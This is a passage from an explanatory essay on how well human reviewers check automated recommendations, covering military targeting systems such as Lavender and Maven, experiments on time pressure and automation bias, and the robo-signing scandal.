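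Parts of the two accounts are compatible. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military's statement mostly describes what directives require, while the officers described what they did. An army can require an analyst to verify every target and still have units in which verification means listening for a man's voice. A name can be unconfirmed until an officer approves it, even if the approval takes 20 seconds, and a database can hold a score for each person.

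The two accounts conflict on other points. The officers said that the army had waived the examination, while the military says that it always requires one. The military also denies using software to predict who is a terrorist, which is hard to reconcile with a lecture one of its own commanders gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. He said the army had first used it in May 2021, and emphasised that people made the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture, which Israeli media had covered at the time. The lecture supports the officers' description of the software, but it took place before the war, so it can't show how thoroughly anyone checked the results after 7 October.

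Later reporting also supports this description. According to the NZ Herald, Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, which lets the army generate many potential targets quickly. Several officers worried that the speed of such tools hid their flaws. Reports to senior leaders did not show how analysts or software had arrived at the intelligence, so a commander who relied on them could not tell which targets most needed a second look.

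Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza, including Lavender, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes more cautiously that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

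The existence of a scoring system is therefore well supported. The 20-second check, the rule that officers needed to confirm only the target's sex, and the 90% result from the sample still depend on the six officers' accounts. Their description of the general practice is somewhat more credible because they agree on it and several of them defended parts of it. Logs of how long officers kept each target open would be better evidence, if the army has them.

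### What the law requires of the person who approves

The main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not ratified it, but many of its rules on attacks also bind states as custom, and the Israeli military says it follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Under Article 57, whoever plans or decides on an attack has three duties that matter here:

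- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.
- They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

Under another article, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate or a minimum review time. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The law allows for cases where a soldier under fire has only seconds to identify the person shooting.

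The strikes Abraham's sources described were different because the targets were at home and, by the officers' account, not fighting. One officer recalled a target who came home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house seven hours later. By then the target had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families were in the building. Someone could have checked again in those seven hours, unless other work prevented it.

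That exception complicates the legal argument. The officer who said an army has no time to investigate every target in war was in effect treating a staff shortage as one of the circumstances. But the army had chosen to put tens of thousands of junior suspects on the list, and it could have attacked fewer of them. If a long enough list could excuse a shorter check, the duty to verify would weaken whenever software got better at producing names. The stronger reading is that an army should slow down when it can't verify its targets, at least when waiting does not endanger its own people. The treaty does not state this explicitly, and military lawyers may well disagree about how much danger justifies haste.

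Time matters to proportionality in a similar way. The military is right that the law judges a commander on the information available before the strike, not on the result. But this doesn't excuse a commander who could easily have obtained better information and didn't try. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for every junior suspect would also be hard to reconcile with weighing each attack separately. The military denies assessing proportionality by category.

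Human Rights Watch concluded that the Israeli tools risked violations of the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. That conclusion doesn't depend on how many seconds of review are enough, because a check that can't tell a civilian man from a fighter does very little to verify the target, however long it takes.

### American targeting with Maven

The fastest publicly known targeting since then has been by the United States. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen. Software draws a box around a possible target. A user can then confirm it, compare the available weapons and order the strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000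 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, ten times what had been possible before. In a sworn declaration filed in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer gave a figure of 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

The totals don't establish that the review was hasty. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work in parallel, and planners can approve targets long before a war starts. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people.

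In exercises, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting team that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The head of the US geospatial intelligence agency said the smaller team had done even better than the larger one, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds per decision, or 72 seconds if 20 people shared the decisions equally. However, not every tactical decision is a strike, and the rate is a goal rather than a measurement of what happens now.

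CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon project behind it, said that staff used to spend about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took ten hours of staff time would have received 18 minutes of analysis. If software assembled the data, staff could handle ten times as many targets and still have more time for judgment, up to an hour for each one.

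By the same arithmetic, once staff handle more than about 33 times as many targets, each target gets less than the original 18 minutes of analysis, even if staff spend all their time on it. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for a book that CSIS cites, that language models add a fivefold increase in speed on top of the tenfold increase from image recognition. At 50 times the old pace, each target would get at most 12 minutes. Cukor's percentages are rough, and nobody has shown that commanders use the saved hours for analysis rather than for more targets.

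Manson's own reporting suggests that some users check very little. GZERO Media (2026) recounts her description of an army targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. This could be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or reasonable trust in software that had usually been right. We can't tell which from one anecdote. He was also accepting possible targets on a screen, which other people may examine before a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. CSET quotes him at the start of a later study of military decision software.

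Maven's identifications have needed checking. Just Security reported that in early tests, the software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those tests are weak evidence about the current version. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) looked for effects on civilians in Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The analysis also can't show that the software increased harm, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it.

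Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to find out who was in it.

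The most notorious strike of the Iran war, however, may have had little to do with AI or rushed approval. It hit an elementary school in Minab during the opening period of rapid attacks. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, a check had worked, but the commanders went ahead anyway. As of July 2026, the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

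### Human control without a number of minutes

American policy on human control mostly concerns autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use such weapons. Software that only proposes a target for a person to approve can fall outside the directive. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, and that committee members were also concerned about AI-generated target lists.

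Senators introduced several bills of their own in May and June 2026. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems for using force make no more errors than trained human operators. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain results to a person for extra review. Mark Kelly's would require commanders or operators to understand the context in which a weapon operates. Just Security notes that nearly all the bills require some human control, but that none specifies how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Under most of the bills, an officer could presumably still approve hundreds of recommendations in a shift. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

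The Pentagon has also resisted limits from its suppliers. Anthropic, whose Claude models provided Maven's language features, refused to allow "any lawful use" of the models or to drop its restrictions on using them for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Anthropic's restrictions would not have limited how quickly officers could approve targets either, since a weapon is not fully autonomous if an officer clicks "accept" for each target.

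International talks have made less progress. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, but the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

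A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered Lavender. The talks have centred on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but in every account of Lavender a person approved the target and a pilot dropped the bomb. Stop Killer Robots wants rules that also address AI in the steps leading up to an attack. For those rules to cover a 20-second approval, states would have to agree on what the approver must be able to find out before the strike.

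## What less time does to a reviewer's judgment

How much an approver can find out depends partly on the time available, but the effect of each extra minute is hard to measure. Comparing reviewers' quick decisions with their slow ones would not properly test Lijo's curve for the detection rate, d(t), because difficult cases take longer and go wrong more often. A reviewer's slowest decisions could therefore contain the most errors even if extra time always helped. The most useful evidence comes from cases where someone else cut the time people had to decide.

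### Patent examiners who get fewer hours after a promotion

The US Patent Office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application, based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts that time by roughly 10% to 15%, so an examiner at GS-14, a senior grade, gets about half as long as one at GS-7. The applications stay about as hard, because supervisors generally assign them at random within a group that handles one technology.

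Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these cuts to measure how time affects decisions. They collected about 1.4 million applications filed since March 2001 and closed by July 2012, and matched them with staff records for some 9,000 examiners. They then compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so any tendency to promote lenient examiners would not skew the comparison. Examiners also wait different lengths of time for a promotion, which helped separate the effect of fewer hours from that of more experience.

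Patent law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting it has to grant it. Examiners who run out of time should therefore grant more patents, and they did. The last two columns show the rise in the grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise adjusted for experience |
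|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Examiners also changed how they worked. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes longer than any other type of rejection, because the examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points. In finished patents, the share of cited earlier inventions that the examiner, rather than the applicant, had found fell by 4 points.

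At the last two promotions in the table, examiners also gain the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague's approval, and these two steps account for more than half of the adjusted rise in the grant rate. A cautious estimate of the effect of time therefore stops at the first GS-13 row, by which point examiners had lost 39% of their hours and their grant rate had risen by 5 points. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks before that, but this would not easily explain why grant rates jumped at a promotion and then eventually drifted down while examiners stayed at the same grade, as if they were learning to work with fewer hours.

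Frakes and Wasserman could not tell which patents were invalid, so they looked at signs of quality, such as whether owners paid to keep their patents in force. Patents granted at GS-14 were 42 percentage points less likely to be renewed at eight years than those granted at GS-7, a fall of 47%. The extra patents granted at GS-14 can't alone explain such a large drop. According to Frakes and Wasserman, the overall grant rate would have been about 54% instead of 68% if every examiner had GS-7 hours. A 19-point rise gives 73%, so about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14 would be extra. Even if owners had abandoned all of these, renewals would have fallen by only about a quarter. Either the shorter examination also affected patents that would have passed anyway, or the 42-point estimate reflects something besides time.

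Patent law presumes that an applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it. This works much like a recommendation that stands unless the reviewer objects, although patent examiners don't sign off on software's proposals. Examiners found fewer reasons to refuse patents when they had less time.

### Radiologists reading at double speed

Sokolovskaya and colleagues ran a smaller but more direct test, a pilot study described in Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma*. Five radiologists each read 12 imaging studies at their normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, with four of the five doing worse when they read faster.

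If each case contained exactly one major finding, their detection rate fell from 90% to 73%. This is fairly close to the 68% that Lijo's curve predicts for a reviewer who starts at 90% and loses half the time, but the sample is too small to establish the curve's shape. Even if all 120 readings were independent, the true increase in major misses could be from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

Five of the major misses at double speed were in the simplest cases, so a reviewer who skims the easy files to save time for the hard ones may miss something major. But outside an experiment, radiologists can cope with pressure in other ways, such as setting a complex case aside until they are less tired.

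A study of ordinary hospital work did not find that spending less time on scans led to more errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* says radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT scans whose reports contained discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on control scans. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant. But with only 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The radiologists also worked at their own pace. If they slowed down for difficult scans and still made more mistakes on them, the averages could be this close even if having less time does cause errors.

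In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin object that many studies of reading speed generalise from a few radiologists and a limited number of images. The objection applies to both of these studies. A naturally fast doctor may also be just as careful as a slow one, so finding that rushing worsens a particular doctor's judgment would not show that an employer should distrust its fastest staff.

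### Machine advice with a countdown

The patent examiners and the five radiologists worked without a machine's recommendation. Recent experiments on reviewers who had one found clear evidence that a good recommendation can make up for lost time, and weaker evidence that a bad one can mislead a hurried reviewer more easily than an unhurried one.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which laboratories need to know before running some genetic tests. Each person judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an estimate from a working AI system. About half of the AI's estimates were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for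 half of the images.

| | No countdown | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right answers that became wrong with wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI improved accuracy overall. It also seemed to soften the effect of the countdown, but that result was not statistically significant. The countdown did not make experts accept wrong advice more often. When they did accept it, their errors were larger, but with only 19 cases on each side, this difference could easily be due to chance.

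In the third row of the table, an answer counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one type of DNA sequencing. With the AI's advice, 38 right answers became wrong and only 29 wrong answers became right. Average accuracy can therefore improve while decisions that depend on a cut-off get worse. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people are not perfectly consistent and no group judged the images twice without help.

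In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 members of the public decided whether two photos showed the same person. Border officers commonly do this task, and may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. The photos disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. The accuracy figures below for participants working alone are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

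| Viewing time | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 |

The less time people had to look, the more the system helped them. The gain was significantly larger at two seconds than at ten. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier photos, showed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant.

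When the system gave the wrong answer, many participants abandoned their own correct one. Their accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, relative to their first answers. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, so they are not good evidence of an effect of haste. But the experiment had only two such pairs at each viewing time, too few to detect a modest effect.

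Participants also overruled the system when it was right. Across all 78 pairs, the system alone made 6 mistakes, while the average person using it made more than 16. Ten seconds was not especially hurried, since people in similar studies usually take five or six seconds when they have no time limit. Trained face examiners might do better, but an organisation can't assume that adding a person, or giving that person more time, will reduce errors.

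Earlier research on reliance is mixed too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and one by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Extra time to think is of little use if the reviewer can no longer see the evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each round, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether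 to fire a missile.

The robot said it could be wrong, and its advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants did worse than chance in those rounds. Their first answers were mostly right, so a partner who disagreed at random usually pointed them to the wrong one.

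Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' simulation could deliberate for as long as they wanted, so it did not test time pressure. But they couldn't look at the marked images again. A medical director who sees only the codes on a bill is in a similar position, and so is an officer who doesn't open the intelligence behind a name. The simulation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because no army would knowingly use a system that gives random advice, and participants had no way to learn from experience that the advice was random.

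People with relevant training may be harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases and the civilians in 18%.

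That estimate adjusts for differences in age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice results. Military training could explain the remaining gap, but so could the date of the test, which the civilians took three years earlier, in 2022. We can learn little about the effect of haste from the experiment, because the researchers did not report how the results differed between 7 and 10 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that people approved Lavender's targets in seconds are probably incorrect. They also warn that training won't help if an army, through its procedures, tells its officers to trust the software too much.

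The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each of the 702 civilians had five easier rounds, and on average four in nine of these came with AI advice. That makes about 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 that the analysis covers.

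Rejecting a correct automated output can also be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### How haste turns into errors

In the simplest case, a reviewer with less time doesn't finish reading. Patent examiners with fewer hours made fewer of the rejections that require comparing several documents. In the face-matching experiment, people who saw the photos for two seconds were less accurate even before the system's verdict appeared. More time can fix this if the reviewer has the file and knows how to judge it.

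Even a reviewer who reads everything can *anchor* on a suggested answer, meaning they start from it and don't move far enough away. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, among experts with the same initial estimate, a 20-point increase in the AI's estimate went with an increase of about 8 points in the final answer, or almost 10 with the countdown. Some of this may not be anchoring, because an expert who ignored the AI and looked more carefully the second time would also tend to move towards a good AI estimate. But that would not obviously explain why the increase was larger with less time.

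Moving towards advice can be reasonable. If the AI is as accurate as the expert and makes different errors, the average of their estimates will usually be better than either alone. But the experts still moved towards the AI when its estimate was poor, though less than when it was good. An earlier paper by the same team, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), suggests that time pressure makes experts less selective about advice. Pathologists under time pressure depended more on AI advice overall, and how close the advice was to their own estimate mattered less. The task was very similar, so this paper is not independent confirmation.

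Haste may make reviewers anchor on a system's recommendation by leaving them less confident in their own judgment. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with under 7% for those who had been definite. A reviewer who has barely read the file has good reason to feel unsure, and the recommendation is then the easiest thing to rely on.

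These experiments may underestimate anchoring in real sign-offs. In the face-matching, drone and aircraft tasks, everyone gave an answer before seeing the advice. A reviewer who opens a case and finds "deny" already filled in may never form their own opinion.

Reviewers can also miss errors because errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer suspects 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones, and needs ten minutes to follow up each suspicion.

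| Per 1,000 cases | 10% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicions that prove right | 80 | 8 |
| Suspicions that prove unfounded | 45 | about 50 |
| Follow-up time per error found | 16 minutes | 72 minutes |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in both columns. But with the better software, about six out of seven suspicions turn out to be wrong, and checking each one takes time that a quota doesn't allow. A reviewer could easily conclude that doubts aren't worth pursuing. Research on automation bias supports the general idea. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

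Better software can thus lower the detection rate even when reviewers have as much time as before, though fewer errors may remain after review. If the share of wrong recommendations drops from 10% to 1% and the detection rate from 80% to 40%, the errors left in 1,000 cases fall from 20 to 6, while the reviewer's corrections fall from 80 to 4. None of the experiments described here varied both the error rate and the time limit, so it isn't known how much haste adds to this problem.

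### Why a 1% override rate is ambiguous

Outside the laboratory, usually the only available figure is how often reviewers change the recommendation. Polish job centre clerks did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and Spanish police officers in about 5%. If reviewers never spoil a correct recommendation, the override rate is

e × d(t)

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong. One number can't reveal both unknowns. The table shows three hypothetical offices that each handle 10,000 cases and change 100 recommendations. In the third, the reviewer reads nothing and changes 1% of cases at random to look busy.

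| | Excellent software, careful reviewer | Poor software, hurried reviewer | Poor software, absent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 111 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Recommendations changed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions after sign-off | 11 | 1,900 | 2,060 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A manager who sees only the last row can't tell the offices apart, even though the first reviewer catches 90% of errors, the second catches 5%, and the third makes the results slightly worse than no review would. To distinguish them, the manager needs the error rate or the detection rate from another source, such as planted test cases.

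A higher override rate wouldn't be proof of good judgment either. Participants in the face-matching experiment often disagreed with the system when it was right, which made their final answers less accurate.

Polish job centre clerks left over 99% of profiles unchanged, and other evidence makes it less likely that they did so because the profiles were accurate. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Staff can find a tool useless without thinking its results are wrong, but they would probably have been more enthusiastic if the profiles had been that accurate.

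The Polish figure may also understate how often clerks disagreed with the system. According to GISWatch, frontline staff collected part of the data in a computer-based interview, and the system gave each entry a score from 0 to 8 before it calculated the profile. A clerk who understood the scoring could have changed the outcome by recording a different answer, without it counting as an override. There is no evidence of whether or how often this happened.

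The 5% override rate in Spain could mean that the program is wrong in 5.5% of cases and officers catch nine in ten errors, or that it is wrong in 25% of cases and officers catch one in five. Even defining an error in a single case is hard, because a low score does not mean there is no risk.

Software can also influence people without giving them anything to override. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in which caseworkers at public employment agencies received forecasts of how long job seekers would remain unemployed. The caseworkers kept the final say, and the forecasts were meant to direct more of their effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers revised their expectations and changed how they divided their effort, but not in the way intended.

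## Why organisations keep the signature

Reviewers who almost never change a recommendation can cost an organisation very little. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours signing 300,000 PXDX denials. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour for a medical director, each signature would have cost the company five cents. Almost any benefit would justify that price, so an organisation can keep paying for signatures without caring much about the signer's judgment.

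Four explanations are plausible, and more than one can apply to the same organisation. The law may require a signature. The signature may shift blame to a person with little control over the outcome. It may be a formal procedure that earns the organisation trust, while the actual work is separate from it. Or review may be redundant, as insurers say it is for simple rules, in which case a quick signature does no harm. A 2010 mortgage scandal is a useful test of these explanations because it involved signatures on a huge scale but no AI.

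### Robo-signing in American foreclosures

In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home (take it because the owner has missed payments). The lender's evidence usually includes an affidavit, which is a sworn written statement. The signer claims personal knowledge of the facts, such as how much the owner owes.

Large mortgage companies had a few employees sign huge numbers of these affidavits, a practice that became known as *robo-signing*. Employees of GMAC Mortgage, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo had to testify about it in the summer of 2010, when homeowners contested foreclosures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*.

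Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. Neither he nor his team checked the information in them, and he did not sign in front of a notary, which the courts required, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. If he had done nothing else for 40 hours a week, he would have had about 104 seconds per document at 6,000 a month, or 62 seconds at 10,000. That is short, but many times longer than Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds, and probably long enough to check one sum of money against a computer record. Lack of time therefore can't fully explain why Stephan checked nothing, and GMAC apparently wanted only his signature.

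Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she did not know the facts in her documents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Managers routinely rely on their staff, often reasonably, but a court that received such an affidavit was relying on checks by people it had never heard of and could not question.

The practice came to light partly by luck. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine, was defending a homeowner for free when he noticed Stephan's name on several documents. He asked another lawyer, Geoffrey Lewis, for help and questioned Stephan under oath that June, according to the ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer, Halting Foreclosures in 23 States*. A deposition the previous December had produced similar information, apparently without effect. By September, GMAC's parent company, renamed Ally Financial, had halted foreclosures and evictions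 in 23 states, according to Marketplace's *“Robo-signing” comes under scrutiny* (2010).

The larger cost came in February 2012, when Ally and four other mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement also covered other alleged abuses, and most of it was relief for borrowers, such as reduced debts, so it doesn't show what the signatures alone cost. After the scandal, ProPublica found that GMAC was still relying on documents Stephan had signed. In another case, GMAC had never been assigned the mortgage, and an employee proposed filing a sworn statement that the assignment document had existed but was lost. It is unclear whether a court received that statement.

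### Where a rule demands a signer

GMAC needed Stephan because courts require sworn evidence before they let a lender take someone's home. Cigna needed its medical directors for a similar reason, since many states require a doctor's review before a medical denial. The way insurers handle approvals, where no such rule applies, is good evidence for this legal explanation. Cigna's PXDX software and EviCore's algorithm both approve cases without human review, and people review only the cases that may be denied.

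A conscientious insurer might draw the same line even if no law required it, because a wrongful refusal usually hurts a patient more than a wrongful approval does. But such an insurer would presumably also want the doctor to read the file.

The law explains why somebody signs, but it doesn't guarantee that the signer does what the law requires. The rules on foreclosure affidavits called for personal knowledge and a notary. Stephan's affidavits had neither, and nobody could tell from the finished documents.

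The legal explanation is weaker for Lavender. The law of war imposes duties on whoever plans or decides on an attack, but it does not require a separate officer to approve each name on a list. The military says that requirement comes from its own directives. An army that only wanted to comply with the law could have made one commander responsible for the whole list, though that commander would still have to do everything feasible to verify the targets.

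### Who takes the blame

A signature identifies someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold a person responsible for an automated system's behaviour even though that person had little control over it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry. This may be accidental or deliberate.

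The scandals only partly fit the idea that signers take the blame for the organisation. The press made Stephan the face of robo-signing, and ProPublica's article on PXDX named three of Cigna's doctors. But Ally had to stop foreclosing and helped pay for the settlement, and patients sued Cigna and UnitedHealth.

Blame may have more influence before anything goes wrong. If someone later questioned a decision, a Polish job centre clerk who had accepted the computer's profile could point to the computer, while one who had changed it would have to defend the change alone. Fear of blame therefore gave clerks a reason to accept the profile, which is a problem if the organisation keeps them to catch the computer's errors.

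The Israeli military's reply to the reporting on Lavender would also place responsibility low in the hierarchy. If its directives require an independent examination of each target, an analyst who approved a wrong name in 20 seconds disobeyed instructions. But if the officers are right that the army waived the examination, analysts would take the blame under those directives for following a policy that came from their superiors.

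It is much harder to show that an organisation adopted a sign-off to have someone to blame. Cigna's published documents discuss savings and customers' reactions, and one former executive recalled lawyers being concerned with legality. But some technology companies now treat the danger as real. IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Amazon's Eric Brandwine proposes that the person who deploys an AI agent should stay responsible for what it does, even if nobody approves each step. That is fairer if this person chose the system and can switch it off. A junior employee who deployed it on a manager's orders would be taking the blame for the manager's decision.

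### Procedure as ceremony

An organisation may also keep a signature because outsiders expect one. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as the proper way to do things. Following these shared beliefs, which they call myths, brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. The formal structure can then become *decoupled* from daily work, so that the two have little to do with each other.

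PXDX fits this description quite well. Nick van Terheyden's denial letter carried a doctor's name, which gave the decision medical authority even if the doctor had contributed no medical judgment. He might have found the same decision about his vitamin D test less convincing if a computer had signed the letter.

According to *Institutionalized Organizations*, organisations that depend on such myths reduce internal coordination and control to stay legitimate. If so, they will probably be reluctant to measure how well their reviews work, because the results could embarrass them. Three examples fit this prediction. Debby Day, the former Cigna doctor, couldn't find out how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, although Cigna calculated a monthly productivity score for each director. naviHealth said it didn't know its denial rates for long-term nursing home residents. The Israeli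 officers said the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior suspects.

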